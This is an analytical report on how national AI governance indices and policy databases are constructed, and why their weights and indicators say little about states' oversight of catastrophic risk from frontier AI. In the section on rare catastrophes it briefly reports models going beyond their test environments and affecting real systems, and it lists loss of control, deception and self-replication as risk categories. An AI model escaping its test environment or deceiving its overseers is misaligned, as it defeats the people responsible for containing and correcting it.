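# National AI governance indices and what they miss about catastrophic risk

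## How a country index is built and what catastrophic risk control means

A national AI index compares countries on some aspect of artificial intelligence. Most indices combine dozens of measurements, and many reduce them to one score per country. Rost (2026), in *The Sentience Readiness Index*, lists the better-known ones: the consultancy Oxford Insights ranks governments on their readiness to use AI, the International Monetary Fund scores 174 countries on economic preparedness, the news company Tortoise Media ranks 83 on AI capacity, and the network-equipment maker Cisco surveys business leaders in 30. A consortium of Chinese research institutions publishes the AGILE Index (AI Governance International Evaluation), which covers more than 40 countries. Some of these publishers focus mostly on innovation and investment, and others on ethics, governance or skills, according to the World Economic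 Forum's *Turning measurement into momentum so agile governance can keep pace with AI*.

Governments and their advisers read these indices. The World Economic Forum's *How countries can build an effective AI strategy* (2022) mentions the Tortoise and Oxford Insights indices in its advice on tracking a national strategy. The consultancy Arthur D. Little drew on global AI indices when it compared ten countries for the government of Singapore, and the policy institute Chatham House has used the Tortoise ranking in its own analysis. Campello, Pelegrina and colleagues (2024) go further in *Mitigating subjectivity and bias in AI development indices*, writing that such rankings "somehow" shape national strategies. That hedge is fair, since a citation in a consultant's review doesn't show that a policy changed.

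The word "index" covers products that work differently. A database, such as the policy collection at the OECD's AI Policy Observatory, gathers records and leaves the judging to the reader. A scorecard, which statisticians also call a scoreboard, judges each country item by item but does not add up the results. A ranking adds them up and sorts countries by their totals. *20 lessons from 20 years* (Saisana, 2023) similarly distinguishes a composite index, which compiles individual indicators into a single score, from a scoreboard, which only collects them around a common concept. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), from the World Internet Conference, an international body based in China, is a scorecard. It places each of 24 countries in one of five tiers on each of 22 indicators and gives no country a total. This makes the results harder to sum up in a headline, but readers can look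 up a particular safeguard, which a single total does not allow.

### From a concept to a rank

The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), written with the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, is the standard guide to building a composite index. It sets out ten steps, from developing a theoretical framework to presenting the results.

Building an index starts with defining the concept it will measure. According to the OECD handbook, "what is badly defined is likely to be badly measured", so builders should decide what they would like to measure before they look at what data exist. The European Commission's *Your 10-Step Pocket Guide to Composite Indicators & Scoreboards* says they should expect to spend up to two-thirds of their time on the concept and the indicators. Part of that work is deciding between inputs and outputs. In the handbook's example, an index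 of innovation performance should count new products but leave out research spending, which is an input. In AI governance, a law that requires safety tests is an input, while a completed test, or a release delayed because of one, is an output.

Index builders then choose the indicators, the individual items to measure. Internationally comparable statistics are often scarce, so builders fall back on surveys, policy reviews and proxies, such as the number of employees who have access to a computer when nobody knows how many use one. They also divide many indicators by population or GDP so that small countries can compete with large ones. This is sensible for schooling but odd for catastrophic risk, because a large population does not make a country's dangerous laboratory any safer.

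Some cells in the table will be empty. A builder can drop the incomplete records or estimate the missing values from the rest of the data (imputation). Most imputation methods assume that whether a value is missing does not depend on what the value is, and according to the OECD handbook there is often no basis for judging whether that holds. The assumption looks doubtful for safety oversight, because a state may publish nothing either to keep its testing secret or because it has nothing to publish. The World Internet Conference records a "No" where its researchers found no evidence of an arrangement, but cautions that one may still exist.

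Normalisation puts indicators in different units on a common scale, usually 0 to 100. The commonest method, min-max scaling, uses the lowest and highest values in the sample:

score = 100 × (country's value − lowest value) ÷ (highest value − lowest value)

So a score of 100 means the best in the sample, which may be far from good enough. If every government tested frontier models badly, the least bad of them would still score 100. The handbook also describes measuring each country's distance from a fixed target, such as the emission cuts in the Kyoto Protocol. That method would require a standard for adequate oversight of frontier AI, and there is no agreed standard yet.

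Most disputes about indices concern the weights. Saisana writes that advocacy groups like indices that advance their cause, while economists and official statisticians are uneasy about the subjective choice of variables and weights. The OECD handbook treats weights as value judgements whichever method produces them. Even equal weights are not neutral. If a builder files ten indicators under infrastructure and two under safety and weights all twelve equally, infrastructure counts five times as much as safety. Including two indicators that track nearly the same thing counts it twice. Campello and colleagues raise both subjectivity and double counting as problems with Tortoise's Global AI Index, which based its weights on how comprehensive the source data were. The handbook had warned against this kind of weighting because it favours whatever is easy to measure.

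The aggregation rule then combines the indicators into one score, usually by multiplying each normalised indicator by its weight and adding the results. In this weighted sum, a high score on one indicator makes up for a low score on another, a property known as compensation. Other rules, such as a geometric mean or a minimum, limit compensation. Sorting the scores gives the ranking.

An invented example shows how much an index's results depend on its weights. Norland and Sudland are two countries in a larger sample, and the index has three indicators.

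| Indicator | Lowest and highest in sample | Norland | Sudland |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI graduates per million residents | 20 and 220 | 200, scaled to 90 | 120, scaled to 50 |
| Share of public agencies that use AI | 10% and 60% | 50%, scaled to 80 | 40%, scaled to 60 |
| Share of new frontier models that a state body tested before release | 0% and 80% | 8%, scaled to 10 | 64%, scaled to 80 |
| Total with equal weights | | 60.0 | 63.3 |
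| Total with weights of 40%, 40% and 20% | | 70.0 | 60.0 |

With equal weights, Sudland leads. If the weight on testing is cut to 20%, Norland leads by ten points, though nothing in either country has changed. If the other two indicators split the remaining weight evenly, the order flips when testing carries 30% of the total. Below that, Norland's graduates and busy public agencies make up for its government testing almost nothing. Neither set of weights is a mistake, and a publisher interested in economic readiness could easily defend the second.

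This is why the European Commission guide advises builders to rerun an index under other plausible choices and to publish ranks with confidence intervals. The Sustainable Development Solutions Network's *Behind the numbers* reports a Joint Research Centre audit of the 2019 SDG Index, which ranks countries on the UN's development goals. The audit found that a gap of two or three places between countries meant nothing, while a gap of ten could be meaningful. Saisana quotes the economist Martin Ravallion as saying that the World Bank's Doing Business ranking was hugely uncertain for the middle 80% of countries and seemed reliable only at the top and bottom.

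A ranking can pass every such robustness check and still measure the wrong thing. Stable ranks do not establish construct validity, the degree to which an index measures what its publisher says it measures. The OECD handbook says robustness is "certainly not" enough to guarantee a sensible index, and that the main challenge in practice is getting the underlying theory right. The handbook's procedure can be applied to any subject, so whether a score means anything depends on the concept and indicators used. Rost, for example, followed it to score 31 jurisdictions on their preparedness for the possibility that AI systems are sentient, and the United Kingdom ranked first with 49 out of 100.

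One partial check is to compare the index with something outside it. The handbook plots the UN's Technology Achievement Index against GDP per head in OECD countries. The two rise together, with an r² of 0.47, so a straight line through the points accounts for a little under half of the variation in income. This is weak evidence, since rich countries may simply buy more technology. The check also requires an outcome that varies and that somebody has measured.

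### Frontier AI, catastrophic risk and frontier oversight

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, and the agents built on them, which plan and carry out multi-step tasks with little human help. A frontier developer is a company or laboratory that trains such systems. The World Internet Conference uses a broader definition that includes specialised models and robots. It sets no threshold of size or computing power, because what counts as frontier changes over time. An indicator based on a fixed threshold can therefore become outdated while the law it describes is still in force.

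Catastrophic risk is the risk of very large and hard-to-reverse harm, for example through AI-aided mass-casualty attacks or loss of control over AI systems. The World Internet Conference defines its category of catastrophic and existential risks in similar terms, and names loss of control, deception, self-replication and the spread of dangerous capabilities as the main cases. It classes fraud, cyberattacks and access to dangerous knowledge as misuse. The two categories overlap, since a pathogen made with an AI system's help would belong in both, and the scale and permanence of the harm seem a better test than the motive behind it. By that test, deepfake scams are not catastrophic, however common they become.

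Frontier oversight is what a state does to find, limit and respond to catastrophic risk from frontier AI. To find it, a state might set up an institute that tests whether new models help people make weapons, or require developers to report serious incidents. To limit it, a state might give itself the legal power to delay a release. To respond, it needs an emergency plan that officials have rehearsed and contacts in other governments. The World Internet Conference matches five of its 22 indicators to catastrophic risk: safety research and risk modelling, adversarial testing, control over deployment, independent verification, and cross-border warnings and exercises. National strategies, ethics codes and AI-literacy campaigns may be worth having, but a country could have all of them without any frontier oversight.

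### Why a rare catastrophe is hard to score

Common AI harms leave a record. The OECD's incident monitor, cited by the World Internet Conference, logged about 2,700 media-reported AI incidents and hazards in 2024 and about 4,600 in 2025. These counts are rough and depend on press coverage, but an index of protection against AI fraud, for example, could at least be compared with them. For catastrophic risk, the same work describes evidence that comes mainly from capability tests and expert assessments, with little real-world exposure.

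The absence of disasters is weak evidence that a state controls catastrophic risk. Suppose one state's arrangements leave a 1% chance of catastrophe each year and another's leave 0.1%. The first has about a 90% chance of getting through ten years unharmed and the second about 99%, so after a quiet decade an observer could hardly tell them apart. Near misses are more informative. The World Internet Conference points to cases, disclosed by OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026, in which models went beyond their test environments and affected real systems. But the number of near misses that come to light depends on how closely people look for them, so the state with better monitoring may well have the worse record.

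Averaging creates a separate problem. If a state blocks four of five routes to the same disaster 99% of the time but leaves the fifth open, its average protection is about 79%, a respectable score, yet anyone who finds the fifth route can use it. The OECD handbook lists this among the general dangers of composite indices, which can disguise serious failings in some dimensions. Where several safeguards protect the same route in sequence, though, a failure in one may do little harm because the next can still catch the problem. How much a gap matters in a given country therefore depends on how its safeguards connect, which a list of weighted indicators doesn't show.

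### Three questions to ask of an index

Three questions determine what a national AI index can show about a state's control of catastrophic risk. The first is whether the index contains any indicators of frontier oversight. A general indicator such as "has an AI law" is not enough, because the law may cover hiring software or the labelling of synthetic images but not the training or release of frontier models.

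If the publisher discloses the weights, readers can calculate how much those indicators can move the score. An indicator that makes up a fifth of a pillar worth 20% of the total counts for 4% of the score. A country that went from worst to best on it would gain four points out of 100, and could gain the same four points by training more engineers.

It also matters whether an index separates states that host frontier developers from those that do not. Lacking the power to stop a dangerous training run on its territory matters little for a government that hosts no frontier developer, but it could be the most important fact about the AI policy of one that hosts several. Most ways of grouping countries do not make this distinction. The World Internet Conference sorts its 24 countries by income, which groups the United States with Italy and Saudi Arabia, and China with Mexico and Thailand.

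## Rankings of AI readiness and capability

The best-known AI rankings are based mostly on desk research. Their publishers combine statistics from bodies such as the World Bank with information from strategies and laws on government websites to produce a score. *The State Of The Art of Existing AI Indexes* (Puerta Pereira, 2025) reviews nine AI measurement projects and sorts most into two groups, one on developing and adopting AI and the other on governance and responsibility. The Government AI Readiness Index, Stanford University's Global AI Vibrancy Tool and the International Monetary Fund's (IMF) AI Preparedness Index are in the development group. Tortoise Media's Global AI Index spans both.

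### The Government AI Readiness Index

Oxford Insights advises governments on technology and also ranks them on AI readiness. The eighth edition of its index (Iida, Rahim and colleagues, 2026) covers 195 countries with 69 indicators, grouped into 14 dimensions and six pillars. Oxford Insights published it in December 2025 with errors in the scores and replaced it with a corrected version in January 2026. In late October 2026 it still listed the 2025 edition as current. The correction was large for some countries. It alone raised the Philippines six places, from the 49th reported in *Philippines improves seven spots in government AI readiness index* (Cruz, 2025) to 43rd.

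Earlier editions measured how ready a government was to use AI in public services. The question is now "To what extent can a government harness AI to benefit the public?" One reason Iida and colleagues give for the change is that the benefits of AI are not inevitable and more capable systems create problems of greater scale and severity, so a government's role extends to limiting the harm. Protection from harm is therefore part of what Oxford Insights set out to measure, and it is fair to ask how much of it the score reflects.

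The pillars do not count equally. The published totals fit these weights:

| Pillar | Weight | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Policy Capacity | 10% | A national AI policy, resources to carry it out, international cooperation |
| AI Infrastructure | 25% | Computing power, supporting technology, data |
| Governance | 15% | Principles for developing and using AI, and arrangements for putting them into practice |
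| Public Sector Adoption | 15% | Digital policy, AI in public services, online government |
| Development and Diffusion | 25% | A mature AI sector, skilled people, use of AI by researchers and businesses |
| Resilience | 10% | Managing the social, economic and environmental effects of AI, and preparing for new risks to national safety and security |

The United Kingdom's weighted pillar scores are 10.00, 18.12, 13.84, 10.34, 17.12 and 8.33, which add up to its published total of 77.75. Australia's add up to 75.73, but Iida and colleagues give its total as 73.11. Only 75.73 is consistent with Australia's rank of ninth, so 73.11 is probably left over from December.

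Governance and Resilience are the two pillars where frontier oversight could appear. Governance covers a government's principles for protecting rights and the public interest, its own practice in the public sector, and how well its regulatory environment can adapt to AI. Its smaller forerunner in the 2024 edition, Governance and Ethics, had five indicators, which Puerta Pereira lists: data protection and privacy legislation, cybersecurity, regulatory quality, ethical AI principles, and accountability. A state could do well on all five without any power over the training or release of a frontier model.

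The Resilience pillar comes closer because its definition expects governments to monitor and prepare for new threats to national safety and security as AI spreads, which fairly describes part of frontier oversight. The regional chapters by Iida and colleagues illustrate the evidence behind it. They attribute the Pacific's fairly good showing on this pillar to Australia and New Zealand, which have set up AI safety institutes and joined the international network of such institutes. In sub-Saharan Africa, they found 13 countries whose strategies include a commitment to monitor AI risks, but only four with a detailed method for assessing them. Many rankings would miss this useful distinction between a commitment and a method. Still, institutes, memberships and written methods are inputs, and they don't show that an institute has tested a dangerous model or that a developer has changed its plans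 because of the results.

The text accompanying a country's total score is sometimes more informative about its control of catastrophic risk than the score itself. The chapter on North America, for example, describes California's SB 53, which Iida and colleagues call the first frontier AI regulation in the United States. The law requires frontier developers to monitor risks and disclose information about them, protects whistleblowers, and sets fines of up to $1 million.

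### How far safety can move the readiness score

Resilience has a weight of 10%, so it can contribute at most ten points out of 100, and only part of the pillar concerns safety and security. If that part made up half the pillar, a government that went from the worst possible safety score to the best would gain five points. Counting every Governance indicator as a safety measure as well would be very generous, and would raise the maximum to 25 points. The AI Infrastructure pillar and the Development and Diffusion pillar together carry 50 points.

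The Resilience pillar has little effect on rank near the top of the table. The United States came first with 88.36 points and scored 78.28 on Resilience. If it had scored zero on that pillar, its total would have been about 80.5 and it would have come second, just behind France at 80.81.

Lower in the ranking, countries' scores are closer together, so the Resilience pillar has more influence on rank. Canada came 12th with 74.66 points. If it had matched Denmark's Resilience score of 90.01 instead of scoring 67.57, it would have gained a little over two points and risen to about fifth. A government that watches its rank therefore has a reason to work on Resilience, but it can also improve its scores on other pillars, because the formula lets high scores offset low ones. The United Arab Emirates came 19th with only 43.15 on Resilience, helped by 97.27 on Public Sector Adoption and 73.77 on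 AI Infrastructure.

Countries with similar Resilience scores can have very different amounts of work left to do. Iceland scores within two points of the United States, and Kenya scores higher than Canada or the Netherlands. These may well be reasonable judgements of how each society is preparing for AI in general, but the United States has several frontier developers to oversee and Iceland has none. The index puts all countries on the same scale, although the chief executive of Oxford Insights, in a note at the front of the report, expects a clearer split to emerge between a handful of "model makers" and the many "model takers" that live with the effects of other countries' models.

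### Three other rankings

The Stanford, Tortoise and IMF indices focus less on government and more on research, business and the economy. The details here come from Puerta Pereira and refer to the 2023 and 2024 editions.

| | Global AI Vibrancy Tool | Global AI Index | AI Preparedness Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publisher | Stanford University | Tortoise Media | IMF |
| Edition | 2023 | 2024 | 2023 |
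| Countries | 36 | 83 | 174 |
| Indicators | 42 | 122 | 28 |
| Components | R&D, responsible AI, economy, education, diversity, policy and governance, public opinion, infrastructure | Implementation, innovation, investment | Digital infrastructure; human capital and labour market; innovation and economic integration; regulation and ethics |
| Weights | Stanford's defaults, which users can change | Tortoise's own, which users cannot change | 25% for each component |

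Stanford's tool computes a weighted average of its eight pillars. The default weights reflect the judgement of the university's AI Index team, but users can change them. The responsible AI pillar has six indicators, each counting submissions on responsible AI topics to a different research conference. A user who cared only about safety and put all the weight on this pillar would therefore be ranking countries by academic output. Countries with more AI researchers tend to submit more of these papers, so even this pillar partly tracks capability. The policy and governance pillar has three indicators: whether the country has a national AI strategy, how much AI legislation it has passed, and how often AI comes up in legislative proceedings. A law to subsidise data centres could raise the last two just as a law to restrain developers could.

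The Global AI Index has the most indicators of the four. Tortoise weights the indicators and combines them into categories, then does the same to turn categories into sub-pillars and sub-pillars into a total score. Puerta Pereira criticises the index for including many indicators that aren't specific to AI, and Campello and colleagues object that the weights depended on how comprehensive the data were. Together, these problems make it hard to say what a difference of a few points means.

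The IMF's index scores countries from 0 to 1 and gives equal weight to four components, one of which is misleadingly called "Regulation and Ethics". That component combines measures of government effectiveness and of voice and accountability (roughly, how far citizens can hold their government to account) with a World Economic Forum survey measure of how well the legal framework adapts to digital business models. None of these concerns the risks of AI. The survey measure may even reward lighter oversight, since a country could score well on it by making room for new products quickly. Elsewhere the index includes fixed telephone lines, postal reliability and tariff rates, which are sensible measures of whether an economy can absorb a new technology.

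### What happens when a country develops AI faster

Suppose a company builds a large computing cluster, raises billions from investors, brings in researchers from abroad, and trains three notable models, one of which it releases for anyone to download. Suppose also that no public body tests any of the models. In Stanford's tool, the country's figures would rise for compute capacity, private investment, AI hiring, net migration of AI skills, notable models, foundation models and open-access foundation models. By a rough count, 27 of the 42 indicators belong to the R&D, economy and infrastructure pillars, and most of those would rise or stay the same.

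The missing tests would not lower any indicator in the tool. The open release is the clearest case, because the tool counts it as a gain and has no entry for the possible harm. The release may deserve credit because it lets researchers and small firms work with a model they could not have trained, but nobody can withdraw the model if someone finds a way to misuse it.

If a government tests a model before release, finds that it gives real help with building a biological weapon, and blocks it, frontier oversight has worked as intended. But the country could score lower because it would have one fewer notable model and perhaps less investment the following year. Scaling each country against the best in the sample adds to the penalty for caution, because a country whose own results stay the same loses points whenever the leader improves.

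The readiness index includes a Resilience pillar alongside its measures of capability, but gives it much less weight. A country that gained ten points in AI Infrastructure and ten in Development and Diffusion would add five points to its total, and its Resilience score would have to drop by 50 points to cancel that gain. Nothing in the formula lowers Resilience when a country acquires more powerful models. The pillar gives credit for preparation, but the amount needed for full marks doesn't obviously grow with the danger. More compute, for example, can increase a country's exposure, but the index counts it only as an asset.

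The criticism that these rankings reward faster AI development applies most directly to Stanford's tool and to the innovation and investment pillars of the Global AI Index. It applies much less to the IMF's index, which depends mostly on schooling, internet access, labour policy and trade. A new frontier model would barely change a country's IMF score, except through R&D spending and a measure of research and patents in frontier technologies.

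None of this shows that a ranking has made a country build AI faster, either. Companies race for profit and governments for military or economic advantage, and a place in a table is a small incentive by comparison. Levy Yeyati (2025), in *Are we ready for AI?*, argues that countries "invest for the index", but his examples are published strategies, patent counts and showcase institutions, all much cheaper than a frontier model. A country could plausibly raise its score this cheaply in the readiness index, where Egypt and Serbia scored 100 on Policy Capacity and Switzerland scored 39. But Switzerland still came 26th overall and Egypt 52nd, so a perfect score on that pillar isn't enough for a high overall rank.

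### Capacity to benefit and capacity to regulate

The publishers can reply that they never set out to measure control of catastrophic risk. Stanford compares the vibrancy of AI activity, the IMF assesses how prepared economies are for AI, and Oxford Insights assesses how far a government can use AI to benefit the public. Construct validity depends on how well an index measures the concept its publisher chose, so omitting catastrophic risk does not by itself make these rankings invalid.

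This reply works well for Stanford and the IMF, as long as readers remember what the scores are for, but less well for Oxford Insights. Iida and colleagues write that their framework should capture whether governments achieve the benefits of AI while upholding rights and protecting national security. Since they include security in the concept, they should be able to justify its weight. Security shares a tenth of the total with jobs and the environment, which might be defensible for a state that only uses other countries' models but is hard to justify for one whose companies train them.

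A better argument for capability rankings is that a state needs AI capability to regulate AI. An official who has never worked with large models will struggle to judge a developer's safety case. Testing a frontier model takes engineers, computing power and secure facilities, and a country with a strong AI sector has more people to recruit from. According to the World Economic Forum, governments without this capability rely on voluntary disclosures and inconsistent reports, with little view of what goes on inside AI systems. Its examples are algorithmic bias and data misuse, but the shortage of evidence would presumably be worse for dangerous capabilities, which developers have security reasons not to disclose.

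The argument seems right, but the rankings count capacity in the country as a whole, and most of that sits in companies. When a frontier developer hires fifty specialists away from a public testing institute, the national stock of talent stays the same while oversight gets worse. Public Sector Adoption doesn't fill this gap, since running a good chatbot in a tax office teaches a government little about whether a model can help someone make a pathogen. A useful indicator of capacity to regulate would be narrower and would measure how many qualified evaluators the state employs, whether they have enough computing power, and whether developers must give them access to models before release.

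A government with all the technical resources to oversee AI can still decide not to use them. Iida and colleagues note, quoting a Harvard ethics centre, that American policy has turned from ethical safeguards towards keeping a competitive edge. If oversight requires both ability and willingness to act, adding their scores is a mistake, because a high score for ability would offset a low score for willingness.

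### How far the rankings agree

These publishers' scores should rise and fall together if they all measure the same thing, readiness, with some error. In November 2025, Levy Yeyati, an economist at Torcuato di Tella University in Buenos Aires, tested this with the indices from Oxford Insights, Tortoise, Stanford and the IMF, plus the OECD's Going Digital indicators. He put the five sets of scores on a common scale and calculated the correlation for each pair. The average was 0.47, where 1 means that two sets of scores line up perfectly and 0 means that they have no linear relation. Squaring that average gives the share of the variation in one index that another accounts for, about 22%.

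Adding the AGILE Index and the Global Index on Responsible AI, which assesses countries on human rights grounds, lowered the average correlation to 0.33, equivalent to about 11% shared variation.

The averages hide a pattern that is more informative than they are:

| Pair | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Oxford Insights and IMF | 0.93 |
| Tortoise and Stanford | 0.88 |
| IMF and AGILE | 0.72 |
| Oxford Insights and AGILE | 0.50 |
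| IMF and Stanford | 0.32 |
| Tortoise and OECD | 0.05 |
| Stanford and Global Index on Responsible AI | −0.44 |

The Oxford Insights and IMF rankings nearly agree with each other, as do the Tortoise and Stanford rankings. The first pair relies more on measures of general state capacity and connectivity, and the second on measures of research and commerce. Some of the agreement between Oxford Insights and the IMF probably comes from overlapping data, since Puerta Pereira lists government effectiveness and mobile phone subscriptions for both the 2024 readiness index and the IMF index. The figure of 0.93 for their agreement is therefore weaker confirmation than it looks.

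The indices can disagree widely about individual countries. India's best and worst ranks across the seven indices were 61 places apart and Estonia's were 30 apart, compared with 12 for the United Kingdom and four for the United States. The disagreement has continued in newer editions. Telecomlive's *India's AI ambition risks outrunning its readiness* notes that India came 27th in the 2025 readiness index but in the top three of Stanford's 2025 ranking.

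Levy Yeyati attributes the divergence to five faults: publishers define readiness differently, measure what is easy to measure, lag behind the technology, judge rich and poor countries by the same standard, and give governments political reasons to game the results. He acknowledges that some of it may come from differences in country coverage, publication dates and types of data. Coverage could matter a good deal, because Stanford's 36 countries probably leave out most of the states at the bottom of the IMF's list, and correlations tend to shrink when the extremes are missing. The OECD's indicators, as he notes, are not specifically about AI, so their near-zero correlation with Tortoise is not very surprising.

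Some of the remaining disagreement arises because the indices measure different concepts, and that part is not a fault. A measure of start-ups and a measure of social protection should rank countries differently. More troubling, his paper finds that the indices diverge even where they try to measure the same thing. When he compared only the innovation and R&D parts of six indices, the average correlation was still just 0.58. Innovation is well documented in patents, papers and company accounts, so publishers are likely to have more trouble agreeing on frontier oversight, much of which happens in confidence.

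His calculations predate the 2025 readiness index, so they don't show how the Resilience pillar relates to other measures. *Are We Ready for AI?* (2026), a peer-reviewed paper from the Inter-American Development Bank, repeats the range of 33% to 47% for the average correlations. Its claim about incentives is slightly more cautious: the flaws "might" lead countries to invest in improving their index scores.

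Both papers propose a replacement that adjusts to each country's circumstances. The 2025 version would apply a set of basic measures to every country, and each could then choose among tracks for innovation, growth, social resilience and development, but it has no track for the safety of frontier AI.

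## Policy databases and counts of AI laws

Readiness scores mix policy with talent, computing power and investment. Policy databases record only what governments have announced, funded or enacted, so they more closely reflect what a state does about AI. The simplest way to compare countries with such a database is to count each country's entries. The count is easy to understand, but a law against deepfakes adds as much to it as one that requires frontier developers to report dangerous incidents.

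### The OECD's policy database

The OECD launched its AI Policy Observatory, a website of policy records and AI statistics, in February 2020. The policy records are now in a database called the Policy Navigator. It holds over 2,000 initiatives from more than 80 jurisdictions, according to the Q&A for the OECD's *AI Policy Toolkit*, up from about 1,300 in *Introducing the OECD.AI Policy Navigator*. Official contact points in governments and international organisations and the OECD's own experts submit the entries. *The OECD.AI Policy Navigator* (2025) explains that each entry shows who submitted or updated it and when.

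Almost anything a government does about AI can count as an initiative in *The OECD.AI Policy Navigator*. It lists guidelines for public servants who use AI, an AI accounting tool called MaliZeka, and the G7's voluntary reporting framework for developers of advanced AI, which is much closer to frontier oversight than the other two. Visitors can filter entries by category, type, status, start year, related OECD AI Principle, and whether they are binding. The filter for binding entries separates law from advice, but it doesn't show whom a law binds.

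Governments mostly report their own initiatives, so the number of entries for a country depends partly on how diligent its officials are. The Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, published an audit of the OECD.AI database as it stood in August 2022. According to the audit's *Executive Summary*, OECD staff told the auditor that some national contact points report everything their country is doing and others report less. Of 814 initiatives, some 30 were blank and four were duplicates. Governments claimed to have evaluated 48 of the remaining 780, but the auditor could find only four evaluations. OECD staff replied that most of the initiatives dated from 2019 and 2020, so it might have been too early to evaluate them. That is a reasonable explanation for new programmes, but *Initiatives by 62 Governments According to the OECD.AI Website*, another part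 of the audit, mentions entries with start dates of 1969, 1984 and 1991.

The audit also shows how much a count depends on classification. The auditor found 41 initiatives when she searched titles for words such as "trust", "responsible" and "ethical", while the OECD's own theme for trustworthy AI contained 170.

The OECD has since rebuilt the database, so the 2022 error rates may no longer apply, but it still relies on governments to report their own policies. Growth in the number of entries is also hard to interpret. In late 2025 the OECD was adding initiatives that governments had reported under the European Union's Coordinated Plan on AI, which could raise an EU country's count without any new policies. The Navigator is also incomplete. The economics consultancy Oxera took most of the policies in its *AI Policy Map* (2026) from it but added others by hand because it lacked them.

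According to *Pilot for the AI Policy Toolkit*, the OECD designed the toolkit to summarise the database entries "without ranking, grading, or evaluating policy effectiveness". Any score built on the database therefore reflects its creators' choices about which entries to include and how much weight to give each.

### The OECD's own indices

The OECD now also publishes an AI index, described in a technical paper released on 19 February 2026 (OECD, 2026). The index combines Observatory data with new measures. Its 28 AI-specific indicators are grouped into five components, one for each of the OECD's policy recommendations to governments: research and development, an inclusive AI ecosystem, governance and policy, skills and jobs, and international cooperation. Frontier oversight has no component of its own, although an indicator of it would fit under governance or international cooperation.

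According to its web page, the *OECD.AI Index* is "not intended as a country ranking" and does not measure in absolute terms how far a country has carried out the recommendations. It is still a composite index, so readers could easily rank countries by their scores. Its coverage is a more serious limit for the study of catastrophic risk, because the index includes only OECD members and so leaves out China, whose best models were close behind the leading American one in early 2026.

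The OECD also scores what it calls AI maturity within its Digital Government Index, which rates governments on six dimensions (*Digital Government Index and Open, Useful and Re-usable Data Index*, 2026). Governments answer a survey and earn points for having a strategy for AI in government, consulting widely on it, having oversight or ethics bodies, being open about the algorithms they use, and using AI in their operations, policymaking and services. The OECD's *Digital Government Outlook 2026* (2026) names Estonia, France, South Korea and the United Kingdom as consistently high performers, and France has all the measures listed above.

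These scores measure ministries' own use of AI. France would get the same score whether French companies trained the world's most capable models or none. The United States, which has the most important frontier developers, and Germany did not take part in the 2025 survey, so neither has a score.

Some of the survey's questions would still be a good template for an index of frontier oversight. Of the 36 OECD countries with data, 30 have at least one institution responsible for AI in the public sector, but only 14 require a risk assessment before an agency deploys an AI system and only 11 audit systems afterwards. The OECD concludes that oversight bodies concentrate on guidance rather than enforcement. An index that measured only whether such an institution exists would give most of these countries full marks. Asking the same questions about frontier models, including whether a public body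 can demand a test and check the results, would probably reveal a similar gap between having an institution and checking systems.

### How Stanford counts laws and legislative attention

The *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026*, the yearly survey from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), has four counts of legal and political activity on AI, but only the first compares countries.

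| What Stanford counts | Coverage | Search method | Figure for 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| National laws | G20 countries | Terms including "artificial intelligence", "machine learning" and "algorithm", in the local language | 11 |
| State laws | 50 US states | "Artificial intelligence" in the final text, plus laws from a commercial tracker | 150 |
| Federal regulations | United States | "Artificial intelligence" in the Federal Register, the government's official journal | 58 |
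| Witnesses at congressional hearings on AI | United States | Similar terms in hearing titles and descriptions, then a manual check | 102 |

For the national laws, Stanford worked with Digital Policy Alert, which tracks digital regulation. An AI agent searches legislative websites and collects pages that look relevant. Google's Gemini model then classifies each document as AI legislation or not, records details such as the sectors covered and the agency responsible, and extracts the passages that support its classification. Stanford's team reviews every document that gets through and can remove laws that were wrongly included, but this review can't recover laws the agent never found.

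Between 2016 and 2025 the United States passed 25 AI-related laws, South Korea 17, France and Japan 10 each, Italy nine, the United Kingdom six and China one. All G20 countries together passed 96. They passed none in 2016 and 11 in 2025, which leaves 85 for the eight years in between, so they almost certainly passed more in at least one of those years than in 2025. Stanford HAI warns against comparing the new figures with those in its 2025 report because the method has changed.

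Stanford's Global AI Vibrancy Tool has used mentions of AI in legislative proceedings as an indicator, but the 2026 report doesn't count them. Its nearest equivalent is the number of witnesses at congressional hearings, which covers only the United States. That number rose from 5 in 2017 to 18 in 2022 and 131 in 2023, and was 102 in 2025.

Counts of mentions and witnesses don't show whether a legislature favours stricter or looser AI rules. In July 2025, for example, the US Senate removed a proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a spending bill. A count of mentions would treat speeches for and against the ban the same. Industry's share of witnesses rose from 13% in the Congress of 2017–18 to 37% in the current one, while government's share fell from 35% to 10%. Some of the industry witnesses may well have asked for stricter rules, but the total doesn't show how many. Stanford sorts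 the witnesses into 12 subjects, such as finance, health and national security, but none is specific to catastrophic risk.

### Eight American laws by subject

Sorting AI laws by what they do makes a count of them more informative. Stanford does not list the 25 US federal laws individually, but its timeline of AI policy news in 2025 includes eight US laws, one federal and seven from the states.

| Subject | Laws | Main effect |
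|---|---|---|
| Intimate images | Take It Down Act (federal), California AB 621 | The federal act makes it a crime to publish intimate images without consent, including deepfakes, and gives platforms 48 hours to remove them. The California law extends existing state rules on such deepfakes. |
| Chatbots | Utah HB 452, California SB 243 | Chatbots for mental health or companionship must disclose that they are AI. Utah also restricts advertising and the sale of health data, and California requires protocols for suicidal users. |
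| Prohibited uses | Texas HB 149 | Bans uses such as behavioural manipulation and the production of child sexual abuse material. |
| Labelling | California AB 853 | Developers of generative AI must ensure that content from their tools carries data about its origin. |
| Right to compute | Montana SB 212 | Limits the state's power to restrict private ownership and use of computing resources. |
| Frontier safety | California SB 53 | Developers of large models must disclose safety protocols and incident reports, and must protect whistleblowers. |

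Only SB 53, of the eight laws counted, places safety duties on frontier developers, and it relies mainly on disclosure. AB 853 also applies to companies that build generative AI, but labelling synthetic video does not stop a model from helping someone make a pathogen. The share of laws that matter for frontier oversight is probably well below one in eight among all 150 state laws of 2025, because the eight come from a timeline of major news, which is more likely to include the most important laws.

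Montana's law arguably deserves a negative score. It allows the state to restrict computing only where the restriction is "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored" to a compelling interest. Preventing a catastrophe would surely qualify as a compelling interest, but a regulator facing a poorly understood danger might have to prove in court that a precaution was necessary. But the law also requires operators of AI-controlled critical infrastructure to have a risk policy and a way for humans to override the system, so a negative score is debatable even here.

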